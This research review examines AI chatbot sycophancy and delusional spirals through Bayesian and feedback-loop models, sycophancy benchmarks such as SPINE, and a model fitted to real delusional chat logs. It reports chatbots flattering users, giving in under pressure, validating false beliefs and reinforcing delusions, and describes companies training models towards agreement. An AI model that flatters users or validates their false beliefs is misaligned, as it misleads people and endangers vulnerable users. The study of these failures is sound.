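If she knew that the bot was a fabricating sycophant with π = 0.5, she should give its validations much less weight. After she voices the false claim, the bot would support it 80% of the time if it were true and 70% if it were false. Each validation should therefore multiply her odds by only 1.14 instead of 1.5, and she would need 35 validations rather than 12 to reach 99%. A contradiction should still divide her odds by 1.5, because only an impartial reply would contradict her.

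In the simulations, informed users learned roughly how sycophantic their bot was. Those with a very sycophantic bot stopped trusting it, and their beliefs stayed near 50%, while those with a mostly impartial bot tended to learn the truth. Catastrophic spirals became rare. PPC Land notes that the vertical axis of the graph for informed users runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naïve users.

The fabricating sycophant still produced significantly more catastrophic spirals than an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards, the rate fell because flattery that constant is easy to detect. At moderate values, a run of agreement could mean either that the bot is flattering the user or that it is fairly honest and the claim is true. A user who has already begun to believe the claim will find the second explanation more plausible.

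### A limit on the informed user's errors

Probability theory limits how often this can happen. If the bot is impartial and the claim is false, each reply multiplies the user's odds on the claim by 1.5 with probability 0.4 and divides them by 1.5 with probability 0.6. The average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6/1.5 = 1. Her odds therefore rise and fall like a gambler's money in a fair game, but their average stays at the initial 1 to 1.

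Suppose each user stops when her odds reach 99 to 1. At most one user in 99 can get that far, because a larger share would by itself raise the average odds above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit holds however long the game lasts, and the French mathematician Jean Ville proved a general form of it in 1939.

The same argument applies to any Bayesian who models the bot correctly, because she corrects for flattery by exactly the amount that keeps the game fair. The informed user does not know π, so her game is fair only on average over the values she considers possible. If she starts from even odds, she therefore reaches 99% confidence in the false claim in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over π. Chandra and colleagues do not mention this limit, but their graph is consistent with it.

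When a naïve user who is 90% sure of the false claim talks to a fabricating sycophant at π = 0.5, she hears support for the claim 65% of the time. Her odds on it therefore grow by an average factor of 1.21 per reply, whereas in a fair game they would stay the same on average. This growth is how her rate of catastrophic spirals can reach 31%.

The informed user's rate can exceed one in 99 at a particular value of π, as long as lower rates at other values offset it. If all real chatbots had a π between 0.1 and 0.5, a range she initially considers only 40% likely, their limit would be about 2.5%. If she is already 75% sure of the false claim when she opens the chat, her odds start at 3 to 1 and the average limit triples to about 3%.

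Chandra and colleagues rightly point out that small rates matter at this scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". But anyone who treats 99% as certain enough must accept some errors, even with perfectly honest sources. An impartial bot misleads a naïve user in about 0.7% of conversations, and the limit on the informed user's spirals is one in 99, or about 1%. Sycophancy can therefore add little to the ordinary risk of misleading evidence for an informed user, as long as her beliefs about chatbots are right on average.

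When an informed user talked to a factual sycophant, the rate of catastrophic spirals rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Among informed users, the factual bot produced even more catastrophic spirals than the fabricating bots did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces. The agreement rates in their model support this. When the user voices the false claim, an impartial bot agrees 40% of the time, a fully sycophantic factual bot 64% and a fully sycophantic fabricator 100%. The user needs many more replies to tell 64% from 40% than to tell 100% from 40%.

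A user who knew she was talking to a fully sycophantic factual bot, which cannot lie, could still learn from it. When it supports the false claim after she voices it, she should multiply her odds on the claim by 1.31. When it contradicts her, both of its pieces of evidence must have pointed to the truth. This makes its disagreement unusually strong evidence, and she should divide her odds by 2.25. A fully sycophantic bot that fabricates evidence never disagrees, so she can learn nothing from it.

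### Whether real users are naïve or informed

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* relays the argument that no real person is more robust than the ideal user, so if she can spiral, real people should fare worse. This argument works for the informed user but not for the naïve one, because a real person who reasons badly but suspects flattery could easily do better than a perfect reasoner who cannot suspect it.

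Some evidence suggests that many people do allow for a chatbot's sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the worry that chatbots push people towards extremes, citing Chandra and colleagues as one of its sources. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with a chatbot for about three minutes or went straight to the decision. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet chatting brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse.

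Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model of users who expect a certain amount of flattery and discount for it. In the model, flattery distorts decisions only if it exceeds what users are used to, or if they don't expect any. Two results fit this account. Chatting made decisions converge more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. And when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, its moderating effect disappeared, though decisions were no further apart than without a chat. These users resemble the informed user, except that they seem to know the usual π instead of relearning it for each new bot.

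The experiment is weaker evidence about delusional spirals. Each side sent only four or five messages per conversation, too few for the 12 net validations that even the naïve user needs. The main result also concerns decisions, whereas Chandra and colleagues model conviction, and the two did not always change together. As the model predicts, people with opposite leanings became surer that their own direction was right after using the more sycophantic chatbot, and the gap between them grew by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap tended to shrink, so its flattery did not raise conviction in the way the model predicts.

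Suspecting a chatbot of flattery does not protect everyone. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. He and Brooks both kept spiralling even though they suspected that their chatbots were flattering them. In studies that Chandra and colleagues survey, some people who notice flattery grow sceptical, while others accept the praise as deserved or even want it. The informed user automatically discounts any flattery she detects, so we cannot use her results to draw conclusions about people who recognise flattery and still enjoy it.

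Ghosh and colleagues assume that flattery barely affects an informed user, which breaks the loop in their equations. This assumption leaves out the uncertainty about π that makes Chandra and colleagues' informed user vulnerable. It may hold for someone who knows exactly how a chatbot behaves, but a general warning that chatbots flatter people does not give a user that knowledge.

### Persuading someone who knows the strategy

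Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user with the judge in Bayesian persuasion, an economic model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. With no further evidence, she acquits everyone. The prosecutor may choose any investigation but must report its result honestly. He picks one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. Each of these 60 is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

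The prosecutor cannot lead the judge to an unjustified belief. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) states the general constraint that the listener's belief, averaged over everything the persuader might report, must equal her initial belief. In the example, the judge ends at a 50% probability of guilt in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%, which averages to her original 30%.

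The limit of one in 99 also follows from the same constraint. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a persuader wants as many people as possible to be 99% sure of it. In 1,000 such cases with one listener each, he can convince all 500 listeners where the claim is true, but only about five of the 500 where it is false. If he convinced any more, a listener who reasoned correctly would no longer be 99% sure. So even the most skilful persuader cannot exceed this limit against a listener who understands his strategy.

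The prosecutor wants one particular verdict, while the sycophantic bot supports whichever opinion the user has just voiced, true or false. It has no strategy for leading her to a false belief. The informed user is also worse off than the judge, because she has to infer π from the replies, while the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy exactly.

Economists also disagree about whether a chatbot can commit itself to a strategy in advance, as the prosecutor does. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that it usually cannot, because it replies after seeing the question and the user cannot verify that it is following a fixed policy. The paper therefore argues for using Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's model of "cheap talk" instead, in which an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to act as if it were slightly higher. The listener knows this and believes only rough statements.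 An adviser that wants to add 0.01 can credibly distinguish seven ranges of numbers, but one that wants to add 0.12 can distinguish only two. In this model, a rational listener gets vague information but is not systematically deceived.

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), by contrast, argue in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that a company can in effect commit to a policy. It cannot weigh each question as it arrives, but it can use training to fix how its chatbot turns evidence into answers. They also ask why a company would choose sycophancy if agreement earned it nothing and users knew its policy. In their model, the user does not know whether the chatbot is as reliable on her topic as the company advertises, and the company wants her to believe that it is.

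For example, suppose a user expects a treatment to lower blood pressure by 10 points, and the chatbot's evidence suggests 20. If the model is as reliable as advertised, this evidence might deserve enough weight to justify an answer of 19. If the model is less reliable, the evidence deserves less weight, and the honest answer might be 15. An answer further from the user's expectation is therefore a sign of a better model, and if users never check, the company does best to have the weaker model exaggerate and answer about 16.7. Cheng and Reshidi prove that some exaggeration remains optimal even if users check every answer.

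Sycophancy appears when users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. A check tends to expose the weaker model, so the company gains by moving some of its answers closer to what the user already believes, which in this example means below the honest answer of 15. The common advice to verify surprising answers could give companies a reason to make their chatbots more agreeable. Checking answers at random would not create this incentive, but the incentive to exaggerate would remain.

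This result is theoretical, and Cheng and Reshidi do not test whether companies reason this way. But it shows that π may depend on how users behave, whereas Chandra and colleagues hold it fixed throughout a conversation. Cheng and Reshidi also predict that sycophancy varies by topic and disappears both where a model is nearly as reliable as advertised and where it knows almost nothing.

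## Models in which the chatbot's agreeableness changes

Ghosh and colleagues hold the loop gain fixed, and Chandra and colleagues hold the sycophancy rate π fixed. In practice, a chatbot's agreeableness can change within a conversation, because each reply depends on the text so far, including the chatbot's own earlier agreement. It can also change over months as developers retrain their models, partly on ratings from users whom earlier versions have influenced.

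### Agreement stored in the text

A chatbot's context, the text of both sides' messages so far, grows with every exchange, although the underlying model stays the same during the conversation. After the chatbot has endorsed a theory three times, a fourth endorsement becomes the more likely continuation of that text, because models learn from human writing, where speakers seldom reverse themselves without a reason. In the linear model, this tendency is part of the chatbot's self-influence, ρb.

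The context contains both the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, so it takes an experiment to separate their influence. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed finished conversations in which users had revealed a task, such as a maths problem, bit by bit. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then blanked out one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one of these changes improved the result, although most changes made no difference.

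A model's earlier replies therefore affect its later ones, but the effect seems to come from only a few of the earlier replies. If sycophancy works the same way, one early endorsement could matter more than the next twenty. However, this evidence comes from ordinary tasks in which nobody was asking for validation.

Tests of sycophancy provide some evidence that both agreement and disagreement can persist. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports that, in tests by Fanous and colleagues, models that had once yielded to a user often kept agreeing in later turns. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested memory systems, which store notes from past chats and add them to the context of new ones. With a system called Zep, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% if the assistant had pushed back in the earlier chats. With another, Mem0, it fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep's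 notes apparently recorded the assistant's stance as well as the user's claims. A memory that kept only the user's claims would preserve the belief without the assistant's disagreement.

### Whether sycophancy rises in long conversations

In *FIGS* (2026), a test with five user messages per conversation, 6% of the sycophantic failures came in the first reply and 31% in the last. An even spread would put 20% in each. But the simulated users also applied more pressure and flattery as the conversation went on, so the rise may be due to the latest message rather than the accumulated text.

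In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran much longer tests. A language model played a user with a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and kept arguing for up to 25 turns. A run ended as soon as the tested model asserted the false belief as its own.

| Model | Gave in by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
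| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

These totals include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model failed to state the correct position even in its first reply. The totals are cumulative, so they would rise even if a model had the same small chance of giving in at every turn. The table therefore does not show that the models became more sycophantic during the conversation. Testing that requires the share of remaining runs that ended in each block of five turns. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this share was 25%, then 27%, 15%, 11% and 17%. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 42% to 7%. The questions on which a model is weakest probably drop out early, which could hide a rise on the others. The clearest lesson is that a long conversation gives a persistent user more chances to get the model to give in. Because each run stopped at the first collapse, the test cannot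 show whether one concession makes the next more likely.

Tang and colleagues also read the reasoning that some models write before they reply. In 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model, this reasoning still contained the correct position, so the pressure had changed the models' replies more than their ability to work out the answer.

A model's stated opinions can also shift without pressure from a user. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models on moral dilemmas and safety before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5's stated position changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. In a version with one-sided persuasion, most of the change came in the early rounds, which looks more like saturation than runaway amplification.

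Conversation length by itself appears to have little effect. Moore and colleagues took transcripts from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals and had newer models write the next reply, varying how much of the earlier conversation was in the context. After allowing for how often the earlier replies showed the same behaviour, they found that another 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

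A chatbot's agreeableness depends more on what the context contains than on how long it is. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages from invented users and measured the rate of inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with a claim that called for correction or doubt. A long conversation about unrelated science and maths lowered the rate by 1.45 percentage points. An equally long conversation full of personal detail raised it by about 2 points, even if the details were about someone else. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised it by 7 points on average, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that models tend to agree more once they have any context about the user, and warned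 that tests without such context may understate sycophancy.

A chatbot can become more agreeable during a conversation, mainly because of what it has learned about the user and how hard the user pushes. The effect of its own earlier agreement is harder to isolate, and the best estimates of it come from models fitted to real chat logs.

### A gain that grows with conviction

According to Ghosh and colleagues, Paul Gallacher's preprint *When sycophancy becomes endogenous* (2026) extends Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian framework by making the chatbot's degree of sycophancy respond to the user's satisfaction. They say this coupling makes delusional spirals faster and can cause sycophancy to arise from the interaction itself, which is the sense of "endogenous" here. In their earlier paper, Ghosh and colleagues say that both Gallacher and Chandra's team use heuristic arguments and case studies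 to explain how users become delusional.

A small change to the linear loop, separate from Gallacher's model, shows why a moving gain matters. Suppose the chatbot responds more strongly the more convinced the user is:

new u = ρu × u + α × b

new b = ρb × b + (β + κ × u) × u

As before, u is the user's conviction in log-odds and b is the validation in the chatbot's replies. Here the user leans towards the claim. The new parameter κ is how much the chatbot's responsiveness grows with each unit of conviction. When κ = 0, the model is the same as the earlier one.

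Take the stable example from before, with both ρ's at 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.6, and a friend who adds 0.1 to the user's log-odds at every exchange. The only difference is that κ is now 0.2 in the last column:

| Exchanges | Confidence with κ = 0 | Confidence with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 61% |
| 20 | 64% | 68% |
| 30 | 66% | 75% |
| 40 | 67% | 84% |
| 50 | 67% | 97% |

The two users are almost indistinguishable for the first ten exchanges. With κ = 0, the loop gain is always 0.72. With κ = 0.2, it starts at 0.72 and equals 0.72 + 0.48 × u, because a rise in conviction gives the chatbot more to respond to and makes it respond more strongly. The gain passes 1 when the user is 64% sure, at around the fifteenth exchange. After that, the loop amplifies small changes that it would earlier have damped.

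The user can still recover at that point. If the friend falls silent after 20 exchanges, validation is still too weak to replace the conviction that fades with each exchange, and the user drifts back to 50%. If the friend falls silent after 40, conviction keeps growing without the friend's help. The tipping point is about 76% when validation has had time to match the user's conviction. Saturation would eventually stop the growth, making the loop bistable, with two stable resting states instead of the one allowed by the fixed gain of 0.72.

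The Bayesian model behaves similarly if π can increase. With a fabricating sycophant, a user who is 75% sure of a false claim moves towards the truth on average when π is below 0.29 and away from it when π is higher. The outcome then depends on whether the chatbot becomes more agreeable faster than the evidence corrects the user's belief.

One result from Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that κ is above zero. Their models agreed inappropriately 14.0% of the time when the user's message signalled that disagreement was welcome, and 34.2% of the time when it signalled that disagreement was unwelcome. But being closed to disagreement isn't the same as being sure. Brooks repeatedly invited disagreement, and ChatGPT reassured him anyway.

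### The lock-in hypothesis

The slow loop runs through training and takes months. Users rate or reuse what a model writes, developers train the next version on data from those users, and the new version influences them again. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can lock a whole population into a false belief that people hold with confidence.

In the formal model, a group of users estimates an unknown number. At each step, every user takes a private measurement with random error. The language model combines everyone's current estimates and broadcasts the result, which each user then combines with their private measurements. Every estimate comes with a stated precision (the inverse of its variance), so confident estimates count for more. The language model weights each user's stated precision by λ₁, and each user weights the language model's by λ₂.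 Users count their own information twice, because their estimates already went into the broadcast.

We can follow the precision round the loop. If every user becomes more precise by one unit, the model adds up λ₁ units from each of them, and each user then takes back a share λ₂ of the total. With N − 1 users and one language model, one unit returns as:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

This is a loop gain for a population. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if the gain is below 1, and that the probability of such convergence is zero if it is above 1. Above 1, new measurements add precision at a steady rate, but the loop multiplies the precision of old ones on every pass, so random errors in the earliest measurements eventually outweigh everything the group learns later. In 15 simulated runs with a gain of 0.9, the estimates approached the truth, while every run with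 a gain of 1.1 settled on a wrong value.

With 100 users, the gain passes 1 once both weights exceed 0.1, so the group can lock in even if everyone discounts everyone else heavily. With a single user and a model, λ₁ × λ₂ would have to exceed 1. That threshold is higher than in the double-counting model described earlier, where any positive weight made conviction grow without limit unless it faded between exchanges. The threshold is higher here because each new broadcast replaces the last one, whereas double counting added every reply to a running total. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

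The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it does not establish how wrong the final belief is. The early errors of 100 independent users partly cancel, so the group could become certain of something very nearly true. The theorem also explains delusional spirals poorly, because a model that pools everyone's opinions should pull an eccentric user like Brooks towards the majority view.

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano to see whether lock-in could happen in ordinary language. Another copy of the model played a trusted authority that read and summarised all their opinions. One of the four topics, all taken from a Reddit debating forum, was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg will be remembered as a failure to her own ideals for not stepping down from the US Supreme Court. Opinions on that question began in two camps, averaging around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and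 after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. On all four topics, the group ended near 0.9 or 0.1.

Copies of one small model may converge more readily than people do. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with 530 people and with GPT-4o simulating each of them, and found the simulated users far more alike than the real ones. The small-model simulation also had no new outside evidence, which in the formal model is the only thing that brings the group back to the truth.

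Finally, Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured their variety, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if the loop exists, variety should start falling faster when a new model version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety suggested a decline after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Over the whole period, the variety of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4's users and rose among GPT-3.5's.

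Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occur. A new version might attract different uses. Even if it does narrow what people write about, that would show only that the model influences users, not that it learned from users whom its predecessor had influenced. Variety of topics is also a poor measure of conviction, since a person can become deluded about a subject nobody else has raised.

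### Retraining on approval

For delusional spirals, agreeableness is the more relevant thing to carry over from one chatbot version to the next. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on human feedback rewards validation because people rate a reply immediately, while regret and entrenched beliefs appear only later, when nobody is collecting ratings.

Kirk and colleagues tested one round of this loop. They trained a Llama model on preferences that 1,500 people had expressed two years earlier, then invited some of the same people back to compare versions without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the retrained models to the original. Those models' replies were also more sycophantic, wordier and more geared towards forming a relationship with the user. Nobody has run the loop through several generations with real users, so it is unclear whether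 later rounds would add as much as the first.

Human preference data may favour agreeableness only weakly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human preferences and found that the most common result was a pair of equally agreeable replies. In a set from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. In a set drawn from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. People often preferred agreement when the user was right. On false moral or interpersonal claims, though, voters on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while the five-country group slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

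Training can enlarge a small bias, even one that does not come from users. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions either promoted or discouraged a value such as supportiveness. They tested 20 values, chosen because they were likely to show the effect. The average gap in inappropriate agreement between the two versions grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. Claude Opus had written the judge's instructions from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, yet its instructions for supportiveness called for rewarding replies that validate the user's views.

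### Training against sycophancy

Correction by developers may keep the slow loop from running away. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update of April 2025, and companies now test for sycophancy and train against it. This adds negative feedback, because more sycophancy leads to more correction. Suppose that training on approval raises sycophancy by 20% with each release. If safety training then removes more than a sixth of the resulting sycophancy each time, sycophancy shrinks from release to release. If it removes less, sycophancy still grows, but more slowly.

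A company that corrects its chatbot's agreeableness can also overshoot, particularly if it acts late. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too flattering and again when it became cold. Responding to both complaints might make agreeableness swing up and down without settling. A company can correct only what it measures, and a test that stops after one reply would have missed 94% of the failures in *FIGS*.

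The evidence on current models fits a partial correction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Since then some models have improved a great deal on delusions in particular. On the real transcripts used by Moore and colleagues, OpenAI's models changed as follows:

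| Model | Sycophantic behaviour | Delusional behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 21% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 16% |

GPT-4o was worse than its predecessor on both measures, and GPT-5.4 has only returned sycophancy to the predecessor's level. Across all the companies tested, newer models were not reliably better. The measured rates may also understate those in real use, because GPT-4o scored far lower in the replay than the chatbots in the original conversations, even though most of those chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues had chosen those conversations for their harmful replies, which would produce part of the gap, but the replay also left out memory and the company's hidden instructions.

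Chatbots now differ greatly in how readily they agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88% across models when no user profile was provided. In simulated conversations with deluded users, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to any degree, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. A single value of π for all chatbots therefore makes little sense in 2026. The same user may be far below the threshold for a spiral with one chatbot and above it with another.

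Tang and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra show that even the better models give way under pressure. Both resisted more when the simulated user defended a stereotype instead of a factual error, giving in within 25 turns in 21% and 20% of those runs, respectively.

Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning would help. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of 17 models, which found that training models to follow human preferences made them more sycophantic, while larger size and training in reasoning made them more resistant. But Moore and colleagues found no reliable benefit from letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning version of a small open model, Olmo 3, gave in on stereotypes in 62% of runs, compared with 44% for the ordinary version.

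## A model fitted to real delusional conversations

Mehta et al. estimated the numbers in their model from the chat logs of 19 people who had been through delusional spirals, whereas Ghosh et al. and Chandra et al. chose theirs for illustration. The model treats a conversation as a series of messages, each of which either endorses a delusion or does not. It estimates how much an endorsement by the user or the chatbot raises each one's chance of endorsing a delusion later. Mehta et al. describe their result as the first quantitative evidence that people and chatbots can form feedback loops of delusion.

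### The people and their logs

The 390,447 messages came from members of the Human Line Project and from people whom journalists had put in touch with the researchers. In each case the user or a relative felt that a chatbot had caused harm. Ten of the 19 users mostly used GPT-4o and one mostly used GPT-5. The logs of the other eight do not show which chatbot they used.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same logs. Nine people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine had long discussions about whether the chatbot was sentient. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe in a method of seeing into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another started by writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot was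 playing. One person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

In the average participant's log, 65% of the chatbot's messages contained praise or encouragement, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Only 2.7% explained away contrary evidence, perhaps because users seldom brought any up.

The donors are not representative of chatbot users in general. Someone who heard a chatbot endorse a strange idea and then forgot about it had no reason to donate a log, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. This selection probably makes the chatbot's influence on users look stronger than it usually is. However, many donors provided long chat histories, with thousands of messages that endorse nothing delusional, so the model can compare delusional stretches with ordinary ones from the same person.

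The logs also vary widely in size. One person contributed 31% of the messages and two people contributed 48%, while five people donated a single conversation each.

### How a program labelled the messages

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify the 390,000 messages because there were too many to classify by hand. The model rated how clearly each message endorsed a delusion on a scale from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 or more counted as an endorsement. The instructions defined a delusion as something impossible or extremely implausible that the writer appeared to believe, and excluded fiction, jokes, metaphors and common beliefs such as astrology. By this measure, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion.

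To check the labels, three people judged 20 user messages and 20 chatbot messages without seeing the program's answers. The program had flagged 12 messages in each sample. Most of the judges agreed with eight of the flags on user messages and nine of those on chatbot messages. They also found two endorsements in each sample that the program had missed. The samples are too small to estimate the error rate precisely, and the judges often disagreed with one another because it is hard to tell from a few lines whether someone means what they write.

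The program may also have done worse on ordinary messages than on this sample, because the researchers picked half of the sample from messages it had already flagged. They also used the program to label 26 other features, such as romantic interest. Across all 28 features, the judges agreed with only 39% of its positive labels on randomly picked messages.

### Four pathways

Mehta and colleagues describe four ways an endorsement can affect later messages. The chatbot can influence the user (belief reinforcement), and the user can influence the chatbot (belief mirroring). A user who has voiced a belief may also go on voicing it (belief entrenchment), and a chatbot may stay consistent with its own earlier replies (self-consistency maintenance).

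The model has one equation for each party:

log-odds that the user's next message endorses a delusion = αH + βCH × zCH + βHH × zHH

log-odds that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion = αC + βHC × zHC + βCC × zCC

H stands for the human and C for the chatbot. In each pair of letters, the first is the source of the influence and the second is the target, so CH means the chatbot's influence on the human. The log-odds here describe how likely a message is to endorse a delusion, whereas in the earlier models they described how likely the user thought a claim was. Each α is the baseline log-odds when nobody has endorsed a delusion yet. Each z is a running total of past endorsements in which older ones count for less, and each β converts that total into log-odds. The equations do not require either party to be human, so they could also describe two chatbots.

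Before each new message, the running total changes as follows:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + endorsements since the last update)

The influence decays at rate λ, with a half-life of ln 2/λ turns, counting only the turns of the party being influenced. Every z resets to zero when a new conversation starts.

The model gives each person their own α's and β's, drawn from a bell curve around the group average. This reduces the risk of mistaking the heaviest users for typical ones. But the decay rates are the same for everyone, so they mostly reflect the people with the longest logs.

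The estimates are as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Influence | Average β | Standard deviation between people | λ | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user (CH) | 1.25 (0.88 to 1.61) | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| User on chatbot (HC) | 5.68 (4.35 to 7.01) | 2.39 | 1.51 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on itself (CC) | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.44) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 2.52 |
| User on self (HH) | 1.01 (0.78 to 1.25) | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.40 |

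The average baselines are −2.98 for the user and −2.57 for the chatbot, which correspond to endorsing a delusion in 4.8% and 7.1% of messages.

### What a single endorsement does

If a user with average parameters opens a conversation by endorsing a delusion, the chance that the chatbot's first reply endorses one rises from 7% to 21%. If it does, the user's next message has a 16% chance of endorsing a delusion, compared with a baseline of 5%. If the user drops the subject, the chatbot's second reply still has a 21% chance of endorsing a delusion, mostly because its first reply did. If the user repeats the belief, that chance is 48%.

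The β of 5.68 for the user's influence on the chatbot overstates the effect on the next reply, because the influence decays to 22% of that value before the reply. The table below therefore gives the amount that one endorsement adds to the log-odds of an endorsement in the target's next message, and the total it adds over all later messages, β/(e^λ − 1), both calculated from the published estimates. The last two columns show how much influence had built up, on average, at each point in the real conversations, and how often it exceeded 2, enough to multiply the odds of an endorsement by more than seven.

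| Influence | Added to next message | Total added | Average in the logs | Share of messages above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| User on chatbot | 1.25 | 1.61 | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot on itself | 0.95 | 4.03 | 1.09 | 25.8% |
| User on self | 0.76 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 2.8% |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots have a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. A single endorsement of a delusion by the user still has more total influence than one by the chatbot (1.61 against 0.92). The chatbot's average influence in the logs is higher because it endorsed delusions almost twice as often, but this difference is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the two averages overlap.

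The chatbot's influence on itself was much larger than any of the others. For a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier endorsements had multiplied the odds of another endorsement by more than seven. This influence also lasted longest. Once it rose, it tended to stay high for 17 chatbot messages, compared with four for the user's influence on the chatbot. The user's influence on themselves tended to stay high for ten user messages, and the chatbot's influence on the user for nine. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

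If they are right, sycophancy in the usual sense is only part of the problem. A chatbot that only mirrored its user would drop a delusion soon after the user did, but this one often keeps bringing it up. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether a chatbot endorses a delusion and whether it can recover after doing so.

### The test for influence on the user

Under the feedback hypothesis, the chatbot influences the user. The rival account is that the delusion would have developed anyway, in which case the chatbot might echo the user without influencing them. Mehta and colleagues therefore fitted a second model without the chatbot's influence on the user and compared how well the two models predicted the labels.

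The full model predicted the labels better than the model without the chatbot's influence. The test statistic, twice the difference in log-likelihood, was 2,988. Because the full model has three extra parameters, a value just over 16 would have been significant at the 0.1% level. But with 180,921 user messages, even a slight improvement in prediction gives a very large statistic. On average, the full model gave each observed label a probability about 0.8% higher, such as 80.6% instead of 80%. The test is strong evidence that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, but they help only a little.

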